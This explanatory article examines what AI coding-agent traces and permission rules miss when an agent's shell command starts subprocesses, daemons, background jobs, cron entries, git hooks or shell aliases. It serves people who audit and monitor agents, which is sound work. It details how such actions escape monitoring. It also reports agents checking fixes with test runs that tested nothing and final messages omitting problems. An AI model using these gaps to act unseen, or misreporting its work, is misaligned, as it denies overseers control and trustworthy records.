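# What agent traces miss when agents start other programs: subprocesses, background jobs and scheduled tasks

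## What does an agent's trace record when the agent runs a shell command?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that act on a computer. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into the model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that carries prompts and results between the model and the framework. The framework and the loop usually come as one program, called the harness. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and GitHub's Copilot CLI are both harnesses in this sense.

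The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for an action, known as a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's next prompt. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the model chooses the shell command, the developer's software runs it in a bash shell, and whatever the command printed (its standard output and standard error) goes back to the model. To debug or audit this loop, operators mostly rely on a trace, which is a timed record of the steps.

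Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test suite. The agent writes a shell script, `run_checks.sh`, and then runs it with a single tool call. The script does four things:

- **A.** It starts a test runner, which spreads the tests over four worker processes.
- **B.** It downloads a fixture (a file of test data) with the command-line program curl.
- **C.** It starts a local database, which stays up for three hours.
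- **D.** It adds a clean-up job to the machine's schedule, for 02:00 every night.

The letters do not indicate an order. The call returns after 42 seconds with exit code 0, well within the two-minute default timeout that Anthropic gives for shell commands in Claude Code.

### How one program starts another

A process is a running program with its own memory and an identifying number, the process ID (PID). It can compute within that memory on its own, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, connect to a network address or start another program. Each request to the kernel is a system call. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* defines the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel.

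On Linux, starting a program usually takes two steps. The first is fork, which duplicates the calling process. According to Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, the copy (the child) has a new process ID (PID), and its parent PID is the PID of the original. Parent and child then run in separate memory, so nothing the child computes later appears in the parent's memory. The child also inherits copies of the parent's open file descriptors, the handles through which a process reads and writes files or connections. Each copy refers to the same open file as the original, so the output of a shell and everything it starts can end up in one stream.

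In the second step, exec, the child calls `execve`, which replaces the program the process is running with a new one (Linux man-pages, *execve*, 2026). The process keeps its PID. The caller also passes the new program's arguments and its environment, a list of strings that conventionally have the form `key=value` (manual page in the collection of CS50, Harvard's introductory programming course).

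When a process exits, it leaves an exit code, which by convention is 0 for success and nonzero for failure. The kernel notifies the parent process, which can then collect the code, but the kernel does not pass the code on to the grandparent. If the parent exits first, the child keeps running. The Linux man-pages note that, by default, a child receives no signal when its parent terminates.

In the example, the harness directly starts only the shell that runs the script. The script then starts the test runner, curl, the database and a short-lived program that edits the schedule, and the test runner starts four workers. That makes at least nine processes, counting the script itself. The chain of parents from any of these processes back to the harness is its process lineage.

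### The spans around a shell command

Traces consist of spans. OpenTelemetry, the open telemetry standard that both Claude Code and Copilot CLI use, defines a span as a unit of work with a name, a start and end time, attributes, and the identifier of its parent span. Spans that share a trace identifier form a tree.

Spans and processes both have parents, so the two trees are easy to confuse, but they are created differently. The kernel creates a process entry whenever a program forks, whether or not anyone planned to monitor it. A span exists only if a programmer wrote code to open it before an operation and close it afterwards. A program without such code can run for hours without adding anything to the trace.

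In Claude Code the instrumentation sits in the harness. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference page for its telemetry, documents the span tree, and for the turn in which the agent runs the script it would look roughly like this:

```text
claude_code.interaction                   the developer's prompt and all that follows
├── claude_code.llm_request               the model asks for ./run_checks.sh
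├── claude_code.tool                      the Bash call
│   ├── claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user  the wait for permission
│   └── claude_code.tool.execution        42 seconds
└── claude_code.llm_request               the model reads the output
```

The `interaction` span covers one turn, from the prompt to the finished response. Each `llm_request` span covers one call to the model and records the model's name, token counts, latency and stop reason, which is `tool_use` when the model stopped to request a tool. The `tool` span covers the whole tool call, and its two child spans separate the time spent waiting for a permission decision from the time the tool spent running. Without that separation, a two-second command could appear to take ten minutes if the developer was away from the keyboard when permission was needed.

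A trace of this kind is a call-level trace, meaning that its smallest unit is a model request or a tool call. The agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, which is a second model conversation with its own tools. The subagent's requests and tool calls nest under the parent's `tool` span because the same harness issues them. A shell command gets no such subtree of spans unless a program inside it reports its own, using identifiers that Claude Code passes in the environment variable `TRACEPARENT`.

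GitHub describes a similar design for Copilot CLI. A developer's application can nest its own span for handling a tool call under the CLI's "execute tool" span, and a separate option controls whether the telemetry includes message content.

### What the harness writes down by default

Claude Code writes no trace by default. According to Anthropic, an operator has to set two variables to turn tracing on (`CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY` and `CLAUDE_CODE_ENHANCED_TELEMETRY_BETA`) and a third to choose where the spans go. Tracing is still in beta, and Anthropic warns that span names and attributes may change between releases, so the names given here may become outdated.

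Once tracing is on, the spans record structure but very little content. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, lists durations, model names and tool names as recorded by default, along with token counts where the model service returns them. Prompts, command text and command output are each recorded only if a further setting is turned on. This is reasonable because a shell command can contain a password, its output can contain customer data, and the trace often goes to an outside monitoring service.

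Running `run_checks.sh` produces the following span, assuming the agent issued the command as `./run_checks.sh` and the developer's settings already allowed it, so the wait for permission is negligible. The `success` field belongs to the execution child span, and the other fields belong to the `tool` span itself.

| Field | Value in the example | When the harness records it |
|---|---|---|
| `tool_name` | `Bash` | whenever tracing is on |
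| `bash_command_class` | `other` | whenever tracing is on |
| `bash_argv0` (the command's first program) | `other` | whenever tracing is on |
| `tool_use_id` | identifier of the model's request | whenever tracing is on |
| `duration_ms` | about 42,000 | whenever tracing is on |
| `result_tokens` | approximate size of the returned text | whenever tracing is on |
| `success` | `true` | whenever tracing is on |
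| `full_command` | `./run_checks.sh` | only with `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` |
| `tool.output` (input and output text) | the command and what it printed | only with `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` |

The two `other` values result from a privacy rule. Claude Code names the first program of a command only if the program is on a fixed list, which includes git and npm. A script that the agent just wrote won't be on that list. Under the default settings, an auditor can therefore tell that the agent ran some shell command for 42 seconds and that it succeeded, but not which script it ran or what the script contained.

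Claude Code can also export a log event, `tool_result`, for each completed tool call, which overlaps with the span. Anthropic lists the event's default fields as the tool's name, success or failure, duration, error category, and the input and result sizes in bytes. The event and the span share a `tool_use_id`, so an analyst can join them. With tool details turned on, the event also includes the command text and other arguments, but Claude Code truncates each argument at 512 characters.

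The limits on output text differ for the model and the trace. Claude Code streams a command's output to a working file and reads the file back when the command finishes. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the model directly receives up to roughly 30,000 characters of a valid result. If the result is longer, the model gets a short preview and the path of a saved file. For a failed command, it gets about 10,000 characters, taken from the beginning and the end of the output. If the operator has chosen to include output in the trace, the trace keeps up to 60 KB per attribute by default.

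The harness writes the `tool.output` event only when a tool call returns without raising an error. "ShellError" is one of the documented error categories, so a script that exits with a failure code probably leaves no output text in the span, just when someone will want to read it. When a command fails, only the execution span gets the status `ERROR`. The `tool` span above it always ends as `UNSET`, so searching for failed `tool` spans by status returns nothing.

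A missing span is weak evidence that nothing happened, because some spans never reach the collecting server. Claude Code sends spans in batches, every five seconds by default, and loses any unsent spans if someone kills the process. Anthropic also says that export errors are silent by default, so if the server is unreachable, the agent keeps working normally and the telemetry is lost.

### Where the record stops

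The harness times and describes only the process it started. It receives no information about that process's descendants except the text printed to the shared output and the first process's exit code. The attribute tables in *Monitoring* don't list PIDs, child processes, files touched by a command or network addresses. They also omit the exit code, which the harness reduces to a `success` attribute.

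Claude Code treats exit code 1 as a valid result for grep, find, diff and a handful of other commands. For example, grep exits with 1 when it finds no match. Claude Code treats a 1 from any other command as a failure. The `success` field presumably follows the same rule, although the reference pages don't say so.

Exit code 0 also doesn't show that every command in a script succeeded. A shell script that doesn't set its own exit code returns the code of its last command. If the last line of `run_checks.sh` adds the nightly job, a 0 shows only that the scheduler accepted the job. The tests may have failed earlier in the script, which received the test runner's exit code but ignored it.

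Here is what the span omits for each of the four actions, even with every content switch on:

- **A, the test run.** The trace has no entry for the runner or its four workers, and so none of their start times, exit codes or file accesses. A summary line such as "212 passed" may survive in the output text.
- **B, the download.** The address that curl connected to is missing, as is the path where it saved the file. If curl prints its progress display, the output text will contain sizes and speeds.
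- **C, the database.** Its PID and its network port are missing. So is the fact that it was still running when the span closed, and all but the first seconds of its three hours of activity.
- **D, the nightly job.** The new entry in the schedule is missing, and adding one normally prints nothing. The run at 02:00 has no span.

The boundary has at least one documented exception. When a shell command makes a git commit and tool details are on, the `tool_result` event includes the commit's identifier and branch. Anthropic evidently added special code to record this side effect, and recording each further one would need special code of its own.

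A command's result can omit a limit that the harness itself imposed. On Linux, Claude Code can cap the memory of its shell commands by placing them in a control group, a set of processes to which the kernel applies a common limit. When the commands can't stay under the cap, the kernel kills one of them, and Anthropic notes that the command's result includes no mention of the cap. If the kernel kills one of the four test workers, the developer has to guess the cause from whatever the test runner prints.

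Zheng and colleagues argue that tracing inside the application is easy to bypass, since "a single shell command escapes" its view. They were presenting a rival system that works in the kernel through eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small monitoring programs there. They based their argument on how these systems are built and did not measure how much activity goes missing. The documented fields support a narrower claim. A trace can include a command's text if the operator opted in, but it records what the command did only to the extent that some program printed it.

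Because the agent wrote the script, the trace can also contain the script's text, in the earlier tool call that created the file. With both the detail and the content switches on, the span for that call includes the text up to the 60 KB limit; the log event keeps the first 512 characters. Another switch, `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, exports the entire conversation with the model and can save it to disk without truncation. An investigator with this text can read the curl line and the line that adds the nightly job, and would know where to look next. But the text doesn't show whether the download succeeded, what the server sent back, which further programs the tests started, or whether the database is still listening.

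## What can happen inside one command without appearing in the trace?

The test run and the download in `run_checks.sh` (actions A and B) start and finish while the harness is timing the command, but the trace records almost nothing their programs do.

### One build and its span

*Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary case in which a coding agent compiled part of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, with `python setup.py build_ext --inplace`. The agent piped the output through `tail`, which passes on only the last lines it receives. The build took 232 seconds and compiled 66 files, but the agent saw only five lines of text.

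Liu and colleagues counted files, not processes, but the process tree follows from how such builds work. With GCC, a common compiler on Linux, it would look roughly like this:

```text
bash                                     the process the harness starts
├── python setup.py build_ext --inplace
│   ├── gcc, file 1 of 66
│   │   ├── cc1 or cc1plus               turns source code into assembly
│   │   └── as                           turns assembly into an object file
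│   ├── gcc, files 2 to 66               each with the same two children
│   └── gcc, once per finished module    runs the linker
└── tail -5                              passes on the last five lines
```

At three programs per file, the 66 files account for 198 programs. The shell, Python and `tail` bring the total to 201, not counting the linker. The table compares the build with what the trace would contain if Claude Code had run the same command with a timeout longer than its two-minute default.

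| | The build | The trace of the call |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | about 200, plus the linker | no list; the command text, if recorded, names `python` and `tail` |
| Files | at least 66 read and 66 object files written | none |
| Network connections | none needed if the dependencies are installed | no field for them |
| Time | 232 seconds over 66 compilations | one duration |
| Output | a full build log | the last five lines, if the operator records content |
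| Result | one exit code per program | one `success` value, taken from the exit code of `tail` |

The network row is a particular problem for an auditor. A build script is a Python program and could open a connection, and the build would leave the same span whether or not it did.

### How many programs does a tool call start?

Shell commands take up most of the time that coding agents spend on tools. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 software tasks with two models. Bash accounted for 80.6% of tool time with one model and 98.8% with the other, and running tests was the largest part of Bash time with both. Peak memory differed by a factor of 13.7 between Bash calls depending on the command, so the tool's name was little help in predicting how much memory a call would use. The paper's headline figure, that operating-system work makes up 55–60% of a task's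 duration, is less useful here because more than half of that work is starting the container and the agent. Zheng and colleagues also sampled CPU and memory only once a second and did not count processes.

In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) counted program starts by recording `execve` calls in the kernel. Hong gave the same 11 coding tasks to ten agent frameworks, not including Claude Code. The median number of program starts per tool call was 3.0 in CAMEL, 10.7 in AutoGen, 15.2 in Smolagents, 51.6 in SWE-agent and 117.2 in MetaGPT. Periodic sampling would have missed many of these programs because they started and exited between two samples.

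These numbers are rough. MetaGPT's median run had about 308 subprocesses and 118 errors, which is hard to reconcile with 117 program starts per call. The range across frameworks is probably more reliable than any single value. One tool call can start a few programs or more than a hundred, depending on the framework.

### What the command's text leaves out

The trace can contain the text of `run_checks.sh` only because the agent wrote the file in an earlier tool call. If a Python program had generated the script, no call would contain the script's text, although the trace might contain the program's code. A command such as `curl … | sh` leaves even less in the trace, because it downloads a script and runs it without the text passing through the model or the harness.

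Package managers routinely do something similar. npm can run scripts supplied by a package's author before or after it installs the package. When pip builds a package from source, it runs that package's build code. The trace records the same `npm install` command whether or not the packages include such scripts.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce social-science results, splits each shell command into its parts and classifies each part by its first word. It puts `python`, `Rscript` and `make` in one category, for executing code. This is a sensible way to count actions, but it gives the same label to a one-line calculation and a program that starts fifty others.

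The hidden program can be another agent. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a design in which an agent writes a script that starts many subagents in parallel, then runs it through its shell tool. Each subagent has its own tools for reading files, writing files and running commands. The parent receives only the subagents' combined output, not a record of their tool calls or file writes. Unlike subagents that Claude Code starts through its own tool, these would appear in the parent's trace as a single shell command, unless they recorded their own spans and sent them to the same place.

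The command recorded in a trace can also differ from the one that ran. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) reports that 12.0% of 7,491 exposed Bash calls changed when Claude Code launched the shell, in sessions that appear to have run on Windows. The study found changes such as lost quotation marks and altered arguments. On Linux, commands that a harness passed directly to Bash as an argument arrived unchanged.

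### Discarded output and misleading exit codes

If nobody records what a program did, its printed output is the next best evidence, but agents discard much of it. In Liu and colleagues' test runs, five out of every six seconds of tool time went to commands whose output the agent had cut with `tail`, silenced with a quiet flag or redirected to a file. One harness they studied, mini-SWE-agent, also switches off progress bars before the tool starts. Limiting output saves space in the model's next prompt, but the harness can't record text it never receives.

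Piping through `tail` can also hide a failure. In a pipeline, the shell connects the output of one program to the input of the next. Bash by default returns the exit code of the last program only. Take this command:

```text
pytest tests/ifds | tail -5
```

If pytest, a Python test runner, fails, `tail` still prints five lines and exits with 0, so Bash returns 0 and the harness records a success.

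Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, asked Claude Code to fix small bugs in pyflow, a Python analysis tool. The project's instruction file for agents gave a test command with an outdated folder name, so the command as written ran no tests and ended in an error. In 64 of 80 runs, the agent made at least one call that ran no tests for this reason. Claude Code flagged none of those calls as an error, because the agents had piped the output through `tail` or `head` every time.

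The error text often still appeared in the output. In all 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first such call printed that the folder did not exist. But in 19 of those runs, the agent first checked its fix with a test run that tested nothing, which never happened when the instruction file was correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 often removed the message as well, by sending error output to `/dev/null`, where Linux discards it. An operator with Claude Code's default settings would see neither the message nor a failed call.

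The researchers chose an instruction they knew to be wrong, so 64 out of 80 is not an estimate of how often agents' tests fail silently in general. It does show that the harness offered no protection when a test command failed before a pipe. Giving the model the exact return code wouldn't help either. *CodeTracer* (2026) puts the return code above the output in its prompt template, but after a pipeline that code would still normally come from the last program.

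Bash has an option, `pipefail`, that makes a pipeline fail if any program in it fails. It has two drawbacks:

- It can raise false alarms. `head` exits as soon as it has enough lines, and the program still writing to it may then die of a broken pipe, which counts as a failure.
- It applies only to the shell that sets it. A pipeline inside `run_checks.sh` needs the option in the script itself.

The agent can instead end its command with `exit "${PIPESTATUS[0]}"`, which returns the exit code of the first program in the pipeline. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can't fully parse such a command, so it stops the command at the timeout instead of moving it to the background.

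The lost text is easier to recover than the exit code. Liu and colleagues modified a harness to copy a command's full output to a separate file while `tail` still passed the same last lines to the agent. They wanted to predict when each call would end, so that a server could manage its memory, and they found no measurable loss in the agent's benchmark score. An auditor could use the same copy, but it would not reveal failures that print nothing. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes an agent whose `cd` into a repository failed without any output at step 2. The agent took the lack of output as success and started building a website in the wrong directory. The first visible sign of the failure came at step 23, when git reported that the directory was not a repository.

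### Web requests

Claude Code has a dedicated tool, `WebFetch`, for reading a web page. Each use of it is a tool call with its own span. The same request made by curl or by a Python script is part of a Bash call, and the trace treats it like any other thing a command might do. Going by the fields that Anthropic documents, the record depends on the route as follows:

| Route | Own tool span | Address in the trace | Response in the trace |
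|---|---|---|---|
| `WebFetch` | yes | in the tool's arguments, with tool details on | the tool's result, with tool content on |
| curl typed as a shell command | no, only the Bash span | in the command text, with tool details on | only if curl prints it, with tool content on |
| curl or Python inside a script | no, only the Bash span | only if an earlier call recorded the script, or the script prints it | only if the script prints it, with tool content on |

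Even a typed address may be incomplete. When curl follows redirects, it can end up at a host that the command never mentions.

Agents can have a legitimate reason to use the shell instead of the web-fetch tool. In the harness that *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes, the web-fetch tool returns only a notice for images and archives, and its description includes the instruction to "use bash with curl if you genuinely need byte access". Action B is an example if the test data is an archive. A count of web-fetch spans therefore gives only a minimum for the number of requests an agent made, and nothing in the trace shows how far the real number is above that minimum.

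Permission rules can miss what a script does, just as traces can. Anthropic lets operators write a rule that allows or denies `WebFetch` for a particular domain. Rules for Bash match the text of the command, and the text `./run_checks.sh` contains no domain. An operator needs something outside the harness, such as a network proxy, to see a request the script makes.

### File changes

Claude Code's editing tools take a file path and new text as arguments, so the harness has a record of which file changed and how. It has no such record when a shell command changes a file. This affects Claude Code's `/diff` command, which shows a project's changes either for the whole working tree or turn by turn. Anthropic says the turn views come from Claude's file edits, not from git, the version-control system. A change made through a shell command therefore appears only under "Current", the view of the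 working tree.

Suppose that in one turn the agent fixes one source file with the `Edit` tool and another with `sed -i`, a command that rewrites a file in place. The turn view lists only the first file. "Current" lists both, but it can mix them with the developer's own uncommitted work and doesn't show which turn the second change came from. Since "Current" relies on git, a file that curl saved outside the repository shouldn't appear in either view.

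Claude Code's feature for rewinding files to an earlier point in a session has the same gap. Anthropic lists changes made by Bash commands as a limitation. The version for developers who build on Claude Code backs up files only before the `Write`, `Edit` or `NotebookEdit` tool modifies them. Anthropic says a rewind in that version doesn't undo what `sed -i` did to a file unless one of those tools had also modified the file in the main conversation. A rewind can therefore leave a project in a state it was never in before, with the agent's direct edits gone and its shell changes still in place.

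Another coding agent, Roo Code, does create checkpoints after commands run, as well as after file modifications, and lets the user compare the current workspace with any of them. Comparing two snapshots would catch the `sed` change. It wouldn't show which program in a command made the change, and it would miss a file that one program created and another deleted before the command ended. It would usually miss GCC's temporary assembly files for this reason, and it would miss a temporary copy of a password file too.

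### When is the missing detail just noise?

Much of what the trace leaves out would interest almost nobody. A developer who wants to know whether scikit-learn compiled doesn't need 201 process records. Anthropic says Claude Code's diff panel hides test files and generated files until the user expands them. The reason seems to be the same.

In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents used an outdated path in 133 runs. They recovered in 130 of those runs, typically within two further calls, and nearly all of them fixed the bug. Subprocess counts are a poor guide to what an agent was working on. Hong attributes 31% of the variation in these counts to the choice of framework and 63% to differences that neither framework nor task explains, which leaves about 6% for the task.

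A reader who cares only about the result, and can check it independently by running the tests again, for example, doesn't need this detail. It matters when the reader also wants to know what else happened along the way, because a good result reveals very little about that. Agents don't reliably include this information in their final messages, which mentioned the outdated path in only 21 of those 133 runs.

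Keeping detailed records only for long tool calls can miss serious events, because a script can send a password to an outside server in well under a second. In one public set of agent runs that Liu and colleagues examined, fewer than 3% of tool calls took up almost two thirds of all tool time, so recording only the long calls would add little overhead and still cover most of that time.

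## What becomes of programs that outlive the call or start later?

By the time `run_checks.sh` returns, the test workers and curl have exited. The database (action C) is still running, and the nightly clean-up job (action D) hasn't started. Almost everything these two do happens after the harness has closed the span.

### How the database outlives its call

Suppose the database is PostgreSQL and the script starts it with PostgreSQL's own start command, `pg_ctl start`. Then the following happens:

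1. `pg_ctl` forks a child, which calls `setsid` and becomes the database server. `setsid` is a system call that moves a process out of the shell's terminal session, the set of processes that can share a terminal.
2. `pg_ctl` waits until the server accepts connections, then exits with code 0.
3. The server has lost its parent, so the kernel assigns it a new one, normally PID 1, the first process on the machine. This step is reparenting.
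4. The script adds the nightly job and exits. The harness has been waiting for the shell it started, so it collects the shell's exit code and closes the span.

```text
while pg_ctl runs                  after the call returns

harness                            harness
└── bash (run_checks.sh)
    └── pg_ctl start               PID 1
        └── postgres               └── postgres
```

If the server crashes an hour later, its exit code goes to PID 1, which throws it away, and the harness receives nothing.

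The kernel's process list shows only each process's current parent. After the call, it shows PID 1 as the parent of `postgres` and nothing that leads back to the script. A monitor that follows parents has to record the lineage in the second or two before `pg_ctl` exits. Recording only the server's PID isn't quite enough, because the kernel reuses the PIDs of processes that have exited.

Unless the script redirects the server's output to a log file, the server keeps writing to the stream it inherited from the shell. A harness that reads this stream until it closes would wait three hours for the call to end. If the harness instead stops reading and closes its end, the server's next write fails, which can kill a program that doesn't handle the error.

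### Four ways to outlive a call

The database is only one of four cases, and they differ in which process ends up as the parent:

| Case | Typical command | Parent after the call returns |
|---|---|---|
| Harness-managed job | `npm run dev`, with the tool's background option on | the harness, or a shell or helper it still runs |
| Shell background job | `npm run dev &` | PID 1 or another adopter |
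| Daemon | `pg_ctl start` | PID 1 or another adopter |
| Work handed to a service | `docker run -d`, `systemctl start`, `crontab` | the service, from the beginning |

In a harness-managed job, the harness starts the command and returns an identifier instead of waiting for it to finish. The harness can still read the output, stop the program and collect the exit code.

Ending a shell command with `&` runs it in the background, so the shell carries on without waiting. A developer at a terminal can bring the job back to the foreground with `fg`, one of the job control commands described in the GNU Project's *Job Control Basics*. An agent usually can't, because the list of jobs exists only in the shell that started them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs each Bash command in a separate process, so if one call starts a development server in the background, running `jobs` in a later call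 would print nothing even if the server is still running.

A daemon is a background program that has left the terminal session it started in. A job that a script starts with `&` normally stays in the shell's process group, so during clean-up a harness can stop both with one signal to the group. That signal doesn't reach a daemon, which has left the group.

Some development tools start a daemon automatically. Gradle, a build tool for Java projects, by default keeps its daemon running after a build until it has been idle for three hours, which speeds up the next build. When the agent runs a second build, Gradle normally passes the work to the existing daemon. The second build's test processes then descend from the first tool call, although the second call caused them. An investigator with a complete process tree could still trace them to the wrong call.

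When an agent asks a service to start a program, that program never descends from the agent. For example, in `docker run -d postgres`, the `docker` program only sends a request to Docker's engine, which was already running. The engine has the database's container started, and the `docker` program prints the container's ID and exits with 0. That ID may be the only thing in the trace that identifies the container. Programs that systemd (the service manager on most Linux systems) or launchd (its macOS counterpart) starts on request don't descend from the agent either.

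### Jobs that start later

cron, a service that runs commands at set times, belongs to the last case, but with a delay. Action D adds a line like this to the developer's crontab, the table of jobs that cron keeps for each user:

```text
0 2 * * * /home/dev/shop/cleanup.sh
```

The first two fields mean minute 0 of hour 2, and the asterisks mean every day. cron checks its tables once a minute, and at 02:00 it starts a shell that runs the script under the developer's account. By then the harness may have been closed for hours. The line includes a time and a path, but doesn't identify an agent, session or tool call.

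A single tool call that schedules a nightly cron job can lead to 365 runs a year. Those runs may differ, because cron runs whatever `cleanup.sh` contains that night, and someone may have edited it since the call. The cron entry doesn't prove that any run took place, because ordinary cron skips a job if the machine is off at the scheduled time. The script's output goes to the user's local mail, if the machine has mail set up, and not to the trace.

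Claude Code's `CronCreate` tool schedules prompts within the current session, unlike cron, which schedules programs on the machine. Claude Code restores any unexpired prompts when someone resumes the session. The harness starts these prompts itself, so their model requests and tool calls should appear in the trace like those of any other turn.

An event can also start a stored command. Git runs the file `.git/hooks/pre-commit`, if it exists and is executable, before each commit. An agent might reasonably install this hook to run a code formatter. From then on, every ordinary commit in that copy of the project starts the formatter, including commits the developer makes by hand weeks later. Git doesn't track its own `.git` folder, so the hook won't appear in a diff of the project.

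Shell start-up files work similarly. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs the user's start-up file (`~/.bashrc`, for example) at the start of a session, captures the resulting aliases, functions and shell options, and applies them to every Bash command. Suppose an agent adds an alias to that file so that `pytest` means `pytest -x`, which stops at the first failing test. In the next session, the trace would record `pytest`, but the shell would run `pytest -x` and list only the first failure. Since October 30, 2026, the Bash tool's shell has prevented this for one command, `which`, by clearing any inherited alias or function with that name.

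A hook or an alias appears as a small file write, or as part of a shell command, in the trace of the session that added it. To connect a later run with that write, an investigator needs either a label that stays on the file until then or a record of who last changed the file.

### When is a command finished?

A harness can treat a command as finished when its first process exits, when the last program closes the output stream, or when no descendant process is still running. These happen at nearly the same time for most commands, but they can be three hours apart for the database.

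OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine and answers through chat apps, uses more than one of these definitions. According to OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool*, an ordinary command on Linux or macOS is complete once its root process has exited and OpenClaw has taken up to 250 milliseconds to collect the remaining output. OpenClaw then discards anything printed by descendants that are still running. If they still hold the output stream open, OpenClaw leaves one small process running to read and discard their output, which avoids the failed writes described above.

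On Linux, OpenClaw's tool result gives the process ID of each program that a command left running, along with a session ID the agent can use to stop it later. If OpenClaw had run `run_checks.sh`, the result would have listed the database. OpenClaw can probably do this because it starts a process registered as a child subreaper for the commands it manages. The kernel gives a child subreaper any orphaned descendants that would otherwise go to PID 1, even if they have moved to another terminal session. On macOS, OpenClaw can't see a program that leaves the command's process group, and the program keeps running after OpenClaw stops.

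OpenClaw has a `durable` option for commands that must survive a restart of OpenClaw itself. On Linux, this option has systemd run the command in its own control group, and OpenClaw counts the job as finished only when that group is empty. The work is handed to a service, but OpenClaw keeps the name of the systemd unit and can check its state later. The stored record includes the owning agent, start time, log path and outcome, but not the command's arguments. After a restart, OpenClaw displays a generic summary in place of the original command.

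Claude Code returns a task ID immediately when the model asks for a background command. It also moves a foreground command to the background when the command reaches its timeout. According to Anthropic, Claude Code instead stops commands that start with `sleep` or run git anywhere in the command. Since a release in early November 2026, Claude Code has moved foreground commands in background subagents after three minutes. A message sent to a running background agent can trigger the move sooner.

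In an ordinary terminal session, Claude Code's background commands have no time limit, but several other things can end them:

- Exiting Claude Code stops them, including processes that have detached from the task's shell with `setsid`.
- A command that a foreground subagent started ends with that subagent.
- Claude Code stops a command whose output passes 5 GB.
- On macOS and Linux, it stops running background tasks when the operating system reports critical memory pressure and the session has been idle for at least 30 minutes.

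As Anthropic words it, the exit rule covers background tasks. In the example, a foreground command started the database and then returned, so the rule doesn't clearly apply to the database.

Docker Agent, Docker's tool for building and running agents, keeps background commands in a separate set of tools. According to Docker's *Background Jobs Tool*, starting a job returns a job ID immediately, and ending the agent's session ends all running jobs. Stopping a job also stops its child processes. Docker gives no rule for the hard case, a program that has detached itself.

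| | Claude Code | Docker Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| First return of a background command | task ID | job ID | session ID and a short piece of the output |
| Later output | in a file, up to 5 GB | in a buffer, up to 10 MB per job | in memory, up to 200,000 characters by default |
| End of the session | stops background tasks, detached processes included | stops all running jobs | stops tracked processes on reset or deletion, except durable ones |

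OpenClaw also lets an agent mark a command as an independent service by starting it with `background: true`, and the user's Stop button then doesn't affect it. A session can have at most 16 of these services. They keep running even after a one-shot run from the command line, because OpenClaw hands them off as it exits. In its non-interactive mode, Claude Code instead terminates background shells about five seconds after the final result and the end of the input stream. If a developer's script asks an agent to start the development server and exit, the server will therefore keep running under OpenClaw but not under Claude Code.

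### What the trace shows after the first return

Suppose the model starts `npm run dev` as a background command in Claude Code. The call returns a task ID almost immediately, so its span should show a very short duration and a success. If the server exits ten seconds later because another program is using its port, the span doesn't change, because it covers only the launch. Anthropic's documentation doesn't list a span for the rest of the command's run.

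The server's error message is in the output file. It reaches the trace only if the model later opens that file with the `Read` tool and the operator has turned on logging of tool content. The message is then recorded in the `Read` call's span, so a reader has to match it to the original command by the file's path or the task ID.

When Claude Code moves a command to the background at its timeout, the result text begins "Command did not complete within its 120s timeout", followed by the task ID and the output path. An operator who doesn't record content has only a duration of about 120,000 milliseconds as a hint. The gap also affects tools that run inside the harness. When Claude Code moves a `WebFetch` or `WebSearch` call to the background so that a waiting message can get through, it never records the result that arrives later, even with content recording on.

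In Docker Agent, the agent has to make another tool call to get a job's later output. One such call waits for the job to finish, by default for at most 60 seconds. If the job is still running by then, the call returns the output so far with a notice, and the job continues, so a returned "wait" call doesn't mean that the job has ended. The operator can also allow a `recall` option, which makes Docker's harness send the job's output back to the model when the job finishes.

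OpenClaw comes closest to recording the end of a job. When a background command exits, OpenClaw by default starts a new model turn that includes the exit code, the duration and the last 2,000 characters of output. Earlier output enters the conversation history only if the agent requests it with the `process` tool. Ordinary finished jobs expire after 30 minutes by default, so an investigator looking the next morning will probably find only the parts of that earlier output that the agent requested. If a foreground command leaves programs running, OpenClaw checks every five seconds whether they still exist and drops the entry when they exit.

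### Jobs that died and jobs that stayed

Some of the clean-up rules can make an agent's accurate statement false within seconds. In a non-interactive run, Claude Code's final message may correctly say that the development server is listening on port 3000. Five seconds later, Claude Code has terminated the server, but the message and the span remain unchanged.

A user can press a key to move a whole Claude Code session to the background. If a foreground shell command doesn't finish within about ten seconds, Claude Code stops it and moves the session anyway. Anthropic warns that Claude then "has no record that the command started" and may run it again. Rerunning a test only wastes time, but rerunning a half-finished database migration could do damage.

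Bugs have stopped other jobs. Claude Code's release notes list a fix for a Linux background service that, after an unclean shutdown, killed itself and every running agent about every 50 seconds. They also list a fix for background sessions that silently stopped mid-turn after the machine woke from sleep. Anthropic doesn't say how many users either bug affected.

The evidence for a 30-minute limit is less certain. *Claude Code Background Task Dies at 30 Minutes?* (Mercer, 2026) relays a user's August 2026 bug report about background commands on macOS. The user recorded two termination signals (SIGTERM) exactly 1,800 seconds apart, but some other tasks ran normally for more than half an hour. Mercer treats the exit code, 144, as consistent with SIGTERM, but that looks wrong. Shells conventionally report 128 plus the signal number, so SIGTERM, which is signal 15, should give 143, the code Anthropic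 also gives for Claude Code itself. The cause was still unknown when Mercer wrote, and another program on the machine could have sent the signals.

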